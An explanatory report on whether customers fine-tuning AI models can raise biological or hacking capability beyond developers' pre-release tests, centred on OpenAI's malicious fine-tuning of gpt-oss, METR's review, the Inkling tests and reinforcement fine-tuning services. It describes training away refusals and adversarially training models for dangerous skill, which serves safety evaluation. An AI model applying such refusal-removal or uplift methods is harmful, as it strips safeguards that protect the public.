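# Can customers fine-tune an AI model into greater biological or hacking skill than its developer tested?

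## What customer fine-tuning changes and what pre-release tests measure

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished AI model on data or tasks chosen for a purpose. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts, and a drug company might use its own laboratory records. The large AI companies test their models before release for skills that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and they choose safeguards based on the results. A customer who then fine-tunes the model produces a different one, which the company may never have tested. How much this matters depends on how much fine-tuning can increase a model's dangerous skills, beyond making it willing to use those it already has.

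### Ways to change a finished model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to predict the next piece of a text. Developers first set the weights by pre-training, in which the model predicts the next word across an enormous body of text. They then train the model for a shorter period to act as an assistant and refuse certain requests. When a customer fine-tunes the model, this further training changes the weights again.

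In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts with good answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar answers. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies tasks and a grader, which is a program or second model that scores attempts, instead of written answers. OpenAI's platform samples several responses to each prompt, scores them with the grader and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A customer who can recognise a good result can therefore train for it without being able to produce one. Continued pre-training uses the same method as the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of raw text, such as a field's journals. It can come before training on tasks or replace it. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains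 a small added set.

The developer's control over fine-tuning also depends on who holds the weights. With a closed model, the company keeps them on its own servers. The customer uploads a dataset, starts a training job and uses the result through the company's interface, so the company can inspect the data, limit the methods on offer or close the account. (OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service and will restrict new self-serve jobs from January 6, 2027.) Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it by any method on their own or rented hardware. The developer can't see that training or take the model back.

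### What developers measure before release

Companies set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of dangerous skill at which they will add stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, for both biology and cybersecurity. A model reaches High in biology when it gives people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It reaches High in cybersecurity when, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses a similar pair for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 when it can significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 when it can replace the scarce specialists a team would need to develop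 a new one.

A refused question scores zero even if the model could have answered it, so testers use a helpful-only model, a version without the refusal training. Anthropic ran much of its biology testing on an early helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1. Specialists tried to plan catastrophic scenarios with it and rated how much it had helped. Automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, covered long virology assignments and questions about virology images. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the image questions, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. The snapshot still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic did not think this significantly affected its conclusions.

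Scores like these justify a release only as part of an argument, and a safety case is such an argument in writing. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting, and gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the period of use as an example limit. The practice comes from industries such as aerospace, nuclear power and car-making (Feakins, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*).

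The simplest kind of safety case is the inability argument, which is that the model is too weak to cause the harm even if someone removed every restriction on it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) splits that claim into several red lines, each with its own evidence that the model has not crossed it. In Clymer and colleagues' version, testers show that the model fails proxy tasks, which are safer stand-ins for the steps of an attack. Two further premises concern fine-tuning. The model must still fail after testers have fine-tuned it to succeed, and it must keep failing however it learns or changes while in use. A developer who has tested only the released model and its helpful-only version has little evidence for either premise.

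OpenAI's framework partly accounts for this. It says testers should match their effort to the access an attacker will have, for example by fine-tuning a model whose weights OpenAI will release. It also treats the results of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do.

The inability argument no longer holds for some models. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) places it at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 skill. Such models have to depend on safeguards for their safety. The argument still holds for thresholds that a model has not reached (Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2) and for weaker models. Customers can fine-tune some of these weaker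 models, including o4-mini, a small reasoning model from April 2025 and the only model that OpenAI's reinforcement service accepts.

### Refusal removal, elicitation and acquisition

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score on a dangerous task by three routes, and it helps to keep them apart.

Refusal removal makes the model comply with requests it was trained to decline, but adds no skill. Elicitation brings out skill that the model has but does not reliably show. For example, a model may be able to carry out the right method but usually start with a wrong one. Acquisition gives the model knowledge or skill it did not have before. Elicitation and acquisition together make up capability uplift, the increase in what the model can do when it is willing. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) also distinguish willingness from skill in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*,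 which describes how OpenAI tried to fine-tune its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as it could.

A helpful-only test measures roughly the skill a customer would have access to after training away the model's refusals, so a customer who does only that gets nothing the developer hasn't seen. The test doesn't measure how much a customer could gain from elicitation or acquisition. Estimating each gain takes different evidence. Elicitation brings out skill the model already has, and a developer can look for that skill with better prompts, better tools and more attempts. Acquisition depends on what the customer's data contain, which the developer may not know.

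### Measuring reach with pass@k

The usual way to tell the two apart is to give the original model many tries. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent try, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on 5% of tries, the chance that it fails twelve in a row is 0.95^12, or about 0.54, so its pass@12 is about 46%. Fine-tuning that raised its single-try success rate from 5% to 46% would increase its ordinary score ninefold, but would only match the chance someone already had by running the original model twelve times. The training would have made the model more reliable, but may not have enabled it to solve any task it couldn't solve before.

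The formula applies to a single task, and a benchmark average can hide how success rates differ between tasks. Two models could both average 5% on 100 tasks, one by having a 5% chance on each task and the other by always solving the same five and never the other 95. With twelve tries per task, the first model's average would rise to 46%, while the second's would stay at 5%. If fine-tuning raised the second model to 46%, it could solve about 41 tasks that it never solved before, which is much better evidence that it gained new skill than the same rise in the first model would be. Readers can't tell which kind of model a developer has if it publishes only single-try averages.

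A run of failures also doesn't prove that a task is out of a model's reach. A model with a 4% chance of success per try will fail 64 times in a row about 7% of the time. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that with an astronomical number of tries, even random text would contain the right answer. "Out of reach" therefore has to mean out of reach within a number of tries that someone could afford.

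### Why reliability can still matter

Elicitation matters even if it only makes a model more reliable. Twelve tries are a fair substitute for a better model only if the user can tell which try worked and can tolerate the failures. An attacker testing a program against a private copy of the target can do both, but an attacker inside a live network may set off an alarm with the first mistake. Someone following a laboratory protocol may need weeks to learn that it was wrong.

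When nobody can check a model's answers, the obvious fallback of taking the most common one seems to work poorly. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on factual questions. Choosing the most frequent of 32 answers improved accuracy only marginally, while reinforcement learning (the method behind reinforcement fine-tuning) raised it by about 27% relative to the starting score.

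Reliability matters more on longer tasks. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, an agent with an 80% chance of success at each step completes it about 11% of the time, while one with a 95% chance completes it about 60% of the time. An agent can therefore go from usually failing to succeeding more often than not by becoming modestly more reliable at each step, without learning anything new.

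### Does reinforcement learning add reach?

Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning can give a model new skills, and most of the evidence comes from small or mid-sized models tested on mathematics, trivia and search. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and images. The trained models solved more problems on the first try, but the originals solved more when both were given many tries. On one mathematics benchmark, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems within 128 tries than the trained version did. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the original model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

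Later work has found the same pattern. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a run in which single-try success rose by 2.1 percentage points while success within 64 tries (pass@64) fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) retested the original model on 29 problems that training had apparently made solvable, and the model solved every one within 64 tries. For factual recall, Yang and colleagues found that the trained model often did as well in one or two tries as the original did in 16 or 32, and that the gap between them had mostly closed by 256 tries.

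The contrary evidence is more mixed in quality. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a search agent on 200 questions and gave the trained and original versions 64 tries at each new question. On questions that needed two linked searches, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 and the original 77, with five problems gained and one lost. They read this as a real expansion of the agent's abilities. But on the mathematics problems they used as a control, which the training did not cover, the agent gained three and lost three, so the search result is not far outside the noise. The search agent in *KARL* (2026) did better in two tries than its original in sixteen, but sixteen tries are too few to rule out that the original already had the skill and rarely showed it.

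*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports a stronger result. Training with a curriculum matched to the limit of what the model could already do raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This fits the explanation in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), where reinforcement learning extended what the model could do only if pre-training had not already covered the task heavily and the training problems were neither too easy nor too hard for the model. Customers choose the training problems, so a careful customer could deliberately meet the second condition.

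Supervised fine-tuning can expand or shrink the range of problems a model can solve, depending on whose answers it imitates. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, expanded that range. When Zhai and colleagues trained an agent on expert demonstrations for the same 200 questions, the number of linked-search problems it could solve fell from 77 to 73.

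On this evidence, ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning looks mostly like elicitation, with some acquisition when the tasks suit it. That is moderately good news for developers, who can estimate much of the elicitation by running the helpful-only model many times and reporting the whole pass@k curve. Sampling will still miss some of it, since Yang and colleagues found that after training, a model's standard single answer was correct for 6–13% of the facts it had previously failed to produce in 128 tries.

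A developer's test results also depend on which training method it uses. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues called supervised fine-tuning the gold standard for showing that a model lacks a skill. But when Yang and colleagues trained one Llama model on a set of factual questions, its score on new questions went from 30% to about 29% with supervised fine-tuning and to 46% with reinforcement learning. A developer that tried only supervised fine-tuning would have wrongly concluded that the model could do no better.

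### The size of a customer's effort

Fine-tuning at customer scale costs from tens of dollars to a few million, and uses from a few dozen examples to hundreds of millions of words. The 200 questions that Zhai and colleagues used are near the bottom of the data range, and the sets of up to 10,000 that Yang and colleagues used are well within it. A customer would use hundreds of millions of words for continued pre-training on a company's archive or a field's literature.

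At the top end, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget, strong technical skills and the ability to collect expert data, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. That last condition sets the upper limit, because someone who could build one would not need a customer's access. Attackers below that limit need more than money. Reinforcement fine-tuning also requires a grader that can tell good work from bad, and for some dangerous skills such a grader may be harder to get than the computing time.

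## OpenAI's attempt to fine-tune gpt-oss for biology and hacking

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could, because it could not withdraw the weights afterwards. It had the money, graders and training tools to do this. Wallace and colleagues, who ran the study, call the method malicious fine-tuning and presented the work at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They scored the model on biology after removing its refusals, again after adding web browsing, and again after training it on biology. Comparing the scores shows roughly how much of the gain came from added skill rather than from removing refusals or adding web access.

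### The attacker and the two kinds of training

The study's attacker has a seven-figure computing budget and good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI used the larger of two gpt-oss models, with about 117 billion weights. Training it took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $4 million, which is also a seven-figure sum. The attacker therefore probably falls short of OpenAI more in expertise, and in the ability to run the failed experiments that come before a successful run, than in the money for the successful run.

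OpenAI also had advantages that this attacker would lack. It used the reinforcement learning system that it uses for its own reasoning models, along with internal datasets and the browsing tasks it had built for Deep Research, its research assistant. It left cost estimates for later work, so the study shows what a very capable team achieved but not how the result changes with spending. Someone with $10,000 might get most of the same gain or almost none of it.

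OpenAI trained gpt-oss in two ways. The first, refusal removal, used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to 0% and, with some adjustment, left scores on general science questions intact. The second tried to raise the model's skill in biology in one version and in hacking in another. Wallace and colleagues point out that someone could raise these skills by accident while training a model for ordinary science or security work.

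### Biology scores before and after

For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on questions from public and internal datasets while letting it use a web browser. In early experiments, the model trailed human experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The team therefore used o3, a closed OpenAI reasoning model, to insert errors into published protocols, and also trained gpt-oss to find them.

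They then ran four main tests:

- Tacit Knowledge has multiple-choice questions on things people usually learn only by working in a field.
- Gryphon Free Response asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat.
- ProtocolQA describes a failed experiment and asks how to fix the protocol.
- TroubleshootingBench does the same with 52 protocols that scientists wrote down from their own laboratory work and that are not online.

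The scores below are approximate percentages from the charts in Wallace and colleagues' paper. On Tacit Knowledge, the final model is about a point below o3 in the charts but a point above it in the text.

| Test | Original model | Refusals removed | Browsing added | Biology training added | o3 | Best rival open model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 80 |
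| Gryphon Free Response | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 (Qwen3 Thinking) | about 20 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1) | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1) | 36.4 |

The human scores were not all calculated the same way. The 80% for Tacit Knowledge is the score of the experts' most common answers. The 80th percentile of individual experts on that test was 63%, which every model beat. The 36.4% for TroubleshootingBench is the 80th percentile among 12 experts with PhDs.

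The largest rise, from 0 to 71.5 on Gryphon Free Response, came mostly from removing refusals. The original model declined to answer, and it scored 62.5 once it stopped refusing. On Tacit Knowledge, the whole gain appeared only when the model had a browser. gpt-oss could use a browser before this fine-tuning, and anyone who downloads the model can give it one, so a developer can measure much of that gain without fine-tuning.

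The last step, training on biology itself, added 0.3, 4.6, 2.6 and 1.1 points on the four tests, or about two points on average. The final model scored only 1.7 points above the original on ProtocolQA, about two of the test's 108 questions, even though the team had built practice material specifically to resemble this test. The 2.7 points on TroubleshootingBench amount to fewer than two of its 52 questions.

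The results were even less encouraging for an attacker on the tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk. These covered human pathogens, molecular biology, virology troubleshooting and rare specialist knowledge. With its refusals removed, gpt-oss averaged about 45% across the four. Browsing raised this to about 48%, and the biology training then lowered it to about 47%. A drop that small could easily be noise, but there's no sign here that the training improved the model's biological skill on tests it hadn't been trained for.

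Wallace and colleagues tried running the model several times on each Tacit Knowledge question and taking the most common answer, as an attacker might, but the score did not improve. This matches what Yang and colleagues found for factual questions.

The argument for release relied mainly on the fine-tuned model's low scores on protocol debugging. On long-form questions about biological threats, the model scored far above the rough expert baseline of 20%, so that test couldn't show that it lacked skill. On the debugging tests, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, it scored well below both o3 and the experts. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such tests, concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High threshold in biology. The model card adds that gpt-oss accepts only text, which limits its use in laboratory work that depends on images.

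### The comparison with rival open models

OpenAI also wanted to know whether releasing gpt-oss would give people anything they couldn't already download, so it compared the model with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while the work was under way. On most of the biology tests, at least one of the three models did about as well as the released gpt-oss without browsing, but on TroubleshootingBench both the original and the fine-tuned gpt-oss were clearly ahead. In the conference version, Wallace and colleagues conclude that the net new harm from the release was limited.

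The team did not fine-tune the rival models or give them the same browsing tools, so it probably understated how dangerous someone could make them. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much danger gpt-oss adds, which is an error on the cautious side. This error has no bearing on how dangerous the fine-tuned gpt-oss is in absolute terms. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that developers need to consider both added and absolute danger.

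### Halving the biology text

When OpenAI pre-trained gpt-oss, it filtered out hazardous material and also cut several sets of ordinary biology text by about half. If this had left the model short of biological knowledge, an attacker might easily improve it by training it on the missing text.

To check whether cutting biology text from gpt-oss's training data had limited its biology skill, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed model whose data OpenAI had not cut in this way. They first removed o4-mini's refusals. The two models scored about the same on both general and biology tests. The team infers that further pre-training on biology text may not give attackers quick gains.

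This inference is weak for a customer with unusual data, because it relies on a comparison of two different models rather than two versions of the same model, and because half of a very large body of text may still contain most of the important information.

The comparison also tests only the halving, not the stronger measure of filtering out hazardous documents altogether. Wallace and colleagues say that training on the filtered-out documents might give an attacker further gains.

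### Hacking scores before and after

Hacking should suit reinforcement fine-tuning because a program can check whether a model has recovered the hidden string in a capture-the-flag challenge. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 of these challenges, which were high-school level, college level or unrated, and kept a professional-level set for the final test. The model worked in a terminal with common security tools and could browse the web. OpenAI blocked every site it could find that contained solutions, and saw no cheating.

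After the training, the model's score on the professional challenges rose slightly but stayed within the error bars of the original model's score. OpenAI reports that the trained version scored 3 percentage points below o3.

That score is a pass@12, so it may hide a gain in single-try success of the kind that Yue and colleagues found in mathematics.

OpenAI also ran the models on five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to chain several steps together. OpenAI rated four as easy and one as medium, and expected that a security professional could solve all five. Every model scored 0% without hints. With hints, Wallace and colleagues report some success, but OpenAI's model card reports none. According to the model card, each evaluation allowed 30 tries. A model with a 10% chance per try would fail all 30 about 4% of the time, so bad luck could explain a zero on one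 range, but it is less likely to explain zeros on all five.

Wallace and colleagues offer an explanation for the small gains in hacking. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing, and neither could help much with hacking. The original model never refused the hacking tests. Even after training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most of the failures they saw came from wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools, ignoring hints or dropping promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on general agent work before release, so a few hundred more challenges were unlikely to fix these habits.

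The team also trained gpt-oss to imitate successful solutions by a precursor of o3, and tried again after having it reword those solutions. They also had the model propose several next steps at each point and pick the best. None of these methods gained more than four percentage points or brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

### The estimate of 367 tries

An attacker could also leave the model alone and keep retrying. Wallace and colleagues estimated how many tries it would take to solve 75% of the professional challenges by fitting a curve to the scores they had:

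pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

This is the ordinary pass@k formula with an added exponent, α. A model tends to fail in the same way each time, so extra tries help less than independent ones would, and α adjusts for this. If α were 0.5, for example, 367 tries would be worth about 19 independent tries. The fitted curve reaches 75% at 367 tries.

The figure of 367 tries is quite rough. It is far beyond the 16 tries per challenge in OpenAI's standard evaluation, and the formula treats the whole set of challenges as one task. If the model has no realistic chance on, say, 30% of the challenges, it will never reach 75%, even if the curve fits well at the start.

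Still, someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own machine could try that many times, though an attacker on a live system usually could not.

### What might have raised the scores further

Wallace and colleagues say they may have underestimated the worst case. Their training data was small and uneven. For example, it covered cryptography challenges well but included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were basic, and earlier work got better results by splitting a task among several cooperating agents. They also relied on reinforcement learning, while many harmful skills depend on knowledge that a model might gain more easily from further pre-training.

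The data limit seems the most important of these for a customer. OpenAI had far better infrastructure than almost any customer, but a security company could have many more than 264 hacking tasks, and a drug company could have laboratory records that OpenAI has never seen. The study provides little evidence of how training on such data would affect the model's skills.

gpt-oss may also have been an unusually unpromising model to start from. OpenAI had trained it with methods similar to those it used for o3, so there was probably not much skill left for more reinforcement learning to bring out. It was weak on facts, and answered 16.8% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, against 23.4% for o4-mini. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, likewise found it good at the reasoning it was built for but with very little knowledge of the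 world. A model like that might gain more from new text than from practice, and OpenAI tested only practice.

Most of the biology tests are harmless stand-ins for steps an attacker would find difficult, and some results have error bars several points wide. This makes it hard to rule out small gains, particularly in hacking.

### METR's review

Before the release, OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to criticise its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Together they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent.

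METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. METR reports that OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but METR's own table lists eight. The difference may be an urgent recommendation to set clear criteria for High capability, which METR considers only partly addressed.

OpenAI changed the study in response to some of the advice. It fixed an early version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated the models' performance, then ran every model again. METR suggested training on tasks more like ProtocolQA, so OpenAI added the practice material with planted errors. OpenAI also spelled out its assumptions about the attacker and showed how much of the change in scores came from refusals.

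OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations that the reviewers made as a group. The first was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly, but OpenAI replied that this would leave a major gap. The second was to let the model choose the best of several attempts in every evaluation, but OpenAI expected little extra gain from this. The third was to work out to what extent an open model could handle requests that closed models refuse.

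METR's remaining concern was about thresholds. It had noticed that o3, which was already close to High, beat the expert baseline on all of the four biology tests then in use except ProtocolQA, so a model's rating could depend on one test. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them or its reasons for choosing them. In the model card, OpenAI uses the expert score of 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench as an indicative threshold, and the fine-tuned model scored almost 11 points below that. But an outsider can't work out how much safety margin OpenAI had without knowing which baselines a model has to beat, and how many.

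METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, though METR says its conclusions did not change. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain, which probably ruled out collecting much new training data.

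The study also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining on the model and then releases the weights for others to build on. Even if the start-up intended no harm, an attacker would then begin from a model with more biological skill than gpt-oss and would need to pay only for the remaining work. This resembles the case of a well-funded customer with its own data, about which the study provides almost no evidence.

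OpenAI first tried malicious fine-tuning on o4-mini, the same model that customers can train through its reinforcement fine-tuning service. It showed the preliminary results and transcripts to METR, one of the reviewers. The published paper gives o4-mini's scores only for a version with its refusals removed, so the results most relevant to that service remain private.

### Later models and the test of Inkling

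The gpt-oss scores are now mostly of historical interest because newer open models score much higher. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports how Inkling, an open-weight model released in July 2026, did on several of the general tests that OpenAI had used. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, gpt-oss scored 14.9% without tools and Inkling 29.7%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems, gpt-oss scored 62.4% and Inkling 77.6%. The two companies ran these tests separately, so small differences would mean little, but these are large. GLM 5.2, another open model in the comparison, scored 40.1% on Humanity's Last Exam.

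AI models have advanced further in hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance. In the gpt-oss study, poor general agent skill seemed to limit the model. The 2025 results can't show whether training on security tasks would help a model that manages its time and tools well more than it helped gpt-oss, or whether such a model would already be so good that little is left to gain.

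Model size may matter too. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. This exposed more dangerous skill in biochemistry and hacking in the larger models. The result doesn't show that training in a particular field also does more for larger models, but it is a reason not to assume the gpt-oss numbers apply to a model like Inkling, which has 975 billion weights.

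Thinking Machines ran its own fine-tuning test before releasing Inkling, which customers can download or train on Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company was focusing on customisation rather than on beating OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. This focus gave it a particular reason to run the test.

*A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that Thinking Machines trained versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and hacking tasks. These versions provided no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. One of them, FAR.AI, looked for dangerous skills in the same fields and found nothing that would meaningfully increase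 risk beyond what other open models already allowed.

The company calls this a study of worst-case capabilities, but it describes only training the model to stop refusing requests. It does not mention training the model to be better at biology or hacking, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The result is therefore reassuring about someone who removes Inkling's safeguards, but it is very little evidence about a customer who trains the model with good data and a grader.

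Thinking Machines also judged Inkling mainly against other open models, though it says that matching them is not enough on its own to justify a release. The problem with this comparison is that the baseline rises with every release. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that a series of open models could reach the High or Critical level this way, without any one of them being clearly more capable than the last.

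## Reinforcement fine-tuning sold as a service

OpenAI trained gpt-oss with a reinforcement learning system that few customers could build for themselves, but from 2025 they could rent one. Customers uploaded tasks and a grader, OpenAI ran the training on its own hardware, and they received a private version of the model. OpenAI said it used the same technique to train its own frontier models. Microsoft, Amazon and Thinking Machines sell similar services. Customers can't download a closed model, so they need a service like this to train one by trial and error, and the terms of the service limit how far they can train it.

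### From preview to wind-down

OpenAI first showed the service in December 2024. In its launch video, *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, staff train o1-mini, a small reasoning model, to identify the genes behind rare diseases. At the time, organisations had to apply to a research programme for access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to build specialized AI models for complex domains*.

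In 2025 OpenAI opened the service to all verified organisations, which could use it to train o4-mini. VentureBeat reported a price of $100 per hour of training, halved for customers who shared their training data with OpenAI. Customers who want to train the stronger GPT-5 this way have to go through Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models on its cloud platform and offers GPT-5 training by invitation. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that GPT-5 training had moved from a preview to a fully supported product, though customers still need approval.

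By then OpenAI had begun to close its own service. The dates are in OpenAI's *Deprecations*:

- On May 7, 2026, OpenAI shut out organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job.
- On July 2, it shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- After January 6, 2027, nobody will be able to start a new job.

Reinforcement fine-tuning was due to end sooner because the service accepts only o4-mini. OpenAI scheduled that model, including customers' fine-tuned versions, to shut down on October 23, 2026. From that date, the remaining customers would have to use other methods, such as supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4.1.

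OpenAI's notice gives no reason for closing the platform, and neither does the part of its email that a customer quoted in the forum post *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. The post's writer guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money. OpenAI said it was retiring o4-mini and other older models to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose the right model. It did not mention dangerous skills in either case, so the wind-down is not evidence that OpenAI found a safety problem with fine-tuning.

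### What other companies still sell

Microsoft will let customers train o4-mini for longer than OpenAI will. Microsoft planned to retire the ordinary version of o4-mini on October 16, 2026, and to stop new customers from training it that day. Existing customers can keep training it until at least April 16, 2027, and can use their fine-tuned models until October 16, 2027. Customers should be able to train GPT-5 until at least February 6, 2027, when Microsoft plans to retire the ordinary version.

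Amazon began selling reinforcement fine-tuning on Bedrock, its platform for AI models, in December 2025. It started with its own closed Nova models. In February 2026, Amazon added two open-weight models, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b, the smaller sibling of the model that OpenAI had tried to make dangerous. (Amazon also sells Nova Forge, which lets customers add new knowledge to Nova by further training.)

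Thinking Machines launched Tinker in October 2025. It gives customers more control than the other services because they write the training procedure themselves, while the company supplies the hardware. Tinker uses LoRA, and customers can download the resulting weights.

| Service | Models for reinforcement fine-tuning | Are the original weights public? | Earliest end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
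| OpenAI | o4-mini | No | October 23, 2026 |
| Microsoft | o4-mini (existing customers) | No | April 16, 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-5 (by invitation) | No | February 6, 2027 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Nova | No | None announced |
| Amazon Bedrock | gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 32B | Yes | None announced |
| Tinker | Inkling and other open-weight models | Yes | None announced |

Whether a model's weights are public matters more for safety than which company runs the training. Because gpt-oss-20b has public weights, a customer whom Amazon turned away could train the same model elsewhere. GPT-5's weights are not public, so Microsoft's refusal would leave a customer with no other copy to train. Providers of closed models can also withdraw a fine-tuned model later, as OpenAI planned to do with every fine-tuned o4-mini.

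### How the training works

OpenAI's customer guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, only outlines the training, and OpenAI has not published its exact algorithm. A widely used public algorithm for this kind of training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard version of GRPO. OpenAI's algorithm may differ in its details.

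GRPO has four steps:

1. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task.
2. The grader gives each attempt a score.
3. The algorithm works out each attempt's advantage, which is how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group.
4. The algorithm changes the weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

The advantage of attempt i, with score r_i, is

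A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Suppose a model attempts a task eight times, scoring 1 on two successes and 0 on six failures. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The advantage of each success is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and that of each failure is (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training then pushes the model strongly towards what it did in each success and more weakly away from what it did in each failure. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so rarer successes get a stronger push.

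If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the mean. The top of the fraction is then zero for every attempt, so the model learns nothing from the task.

The algorithm also restrains changes to the model in two ways. It stops rewarding a change once an attempt has become much more or less likely than it was when the model produced it, a limit Jayadas and colleagues set at 20%. It also penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting version. Both make training more stable, but they mean that a large change in behaviour takes many small updates.

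### Tasks the model never solves

A customer therefore needs tasks that the model already solves some of the time. OpenAI told customers that reinforcement fine-tuning can't raise a model's success rate on a task if that rate is 0%. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* likewise advises starting with a task that the model can "already solve occasionally".

When a model rarely succeeds, few groups of attempts are useful for training it. If it succeeds on 5% of attempts, about 34% of groups of eight attempts will contain at least one success. At a 1% success rate, about 8% of groups will, and at 0.1%, fewer than 1% will. A customer with 200 tasks would get about 15 useful groups from each pass through the data at a 1% success rate, but only one or two at 0.1%. Larger groups and more passes would help, but they cost more.

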